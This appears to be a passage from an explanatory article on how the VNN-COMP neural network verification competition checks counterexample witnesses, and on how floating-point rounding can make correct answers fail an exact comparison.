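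The new check has two steps. The input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing neural networks, and compare the result with the output condition:

- If the output meets the condition exactly, the witness is valid. It earns the points and proves any "unreachable" answer wrong.
- If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its witness does not count against other tools.
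- In all other cases, the tool receives the penalty.

The near miss in the running example falls under the second rule. Both tools get their points, although they contradict each other.

A verifier can easily fail the first step because of rounding. Suppose an input may be at most 0.1. The closest number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which GPUs commonly use, is about 0.1000000015. A tool that sets the input to its upper limit and outputs this number exceeds the limit by about one part in a hundred million. This made no difference under the old rules, but the new ones require an exact comparison, which rejects the witness, and the tool loses 150 points for an answer that is correct for practical purposes. SafeNLP specifies ranges for 30 input numbers, and the error can occur in any of them. Whether this happened to NeuralSAT is unknown.

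Ladner and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the second step. The reference program also rounds, so another version of it, or another processor, may get a slightly different result. Fixing the version makes the verdicts repeatable, but a witness very close to the boundary can still be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

PyRAT is one of the few tools in the competition whose developers claim to account for rounding in their bounds, but only for its CPU mode. Another option is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 such verification tasks in plain C and uses them to test eight general software verifiers. Its networks have up to 170,000 parameters, while the largest in VNN-COMP has 138 million.

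The organisers still have no equivalent of the witness check for "unreachable" answers. One of their stated long-term goals is to require proofs of such answers, like those PICID already produces.
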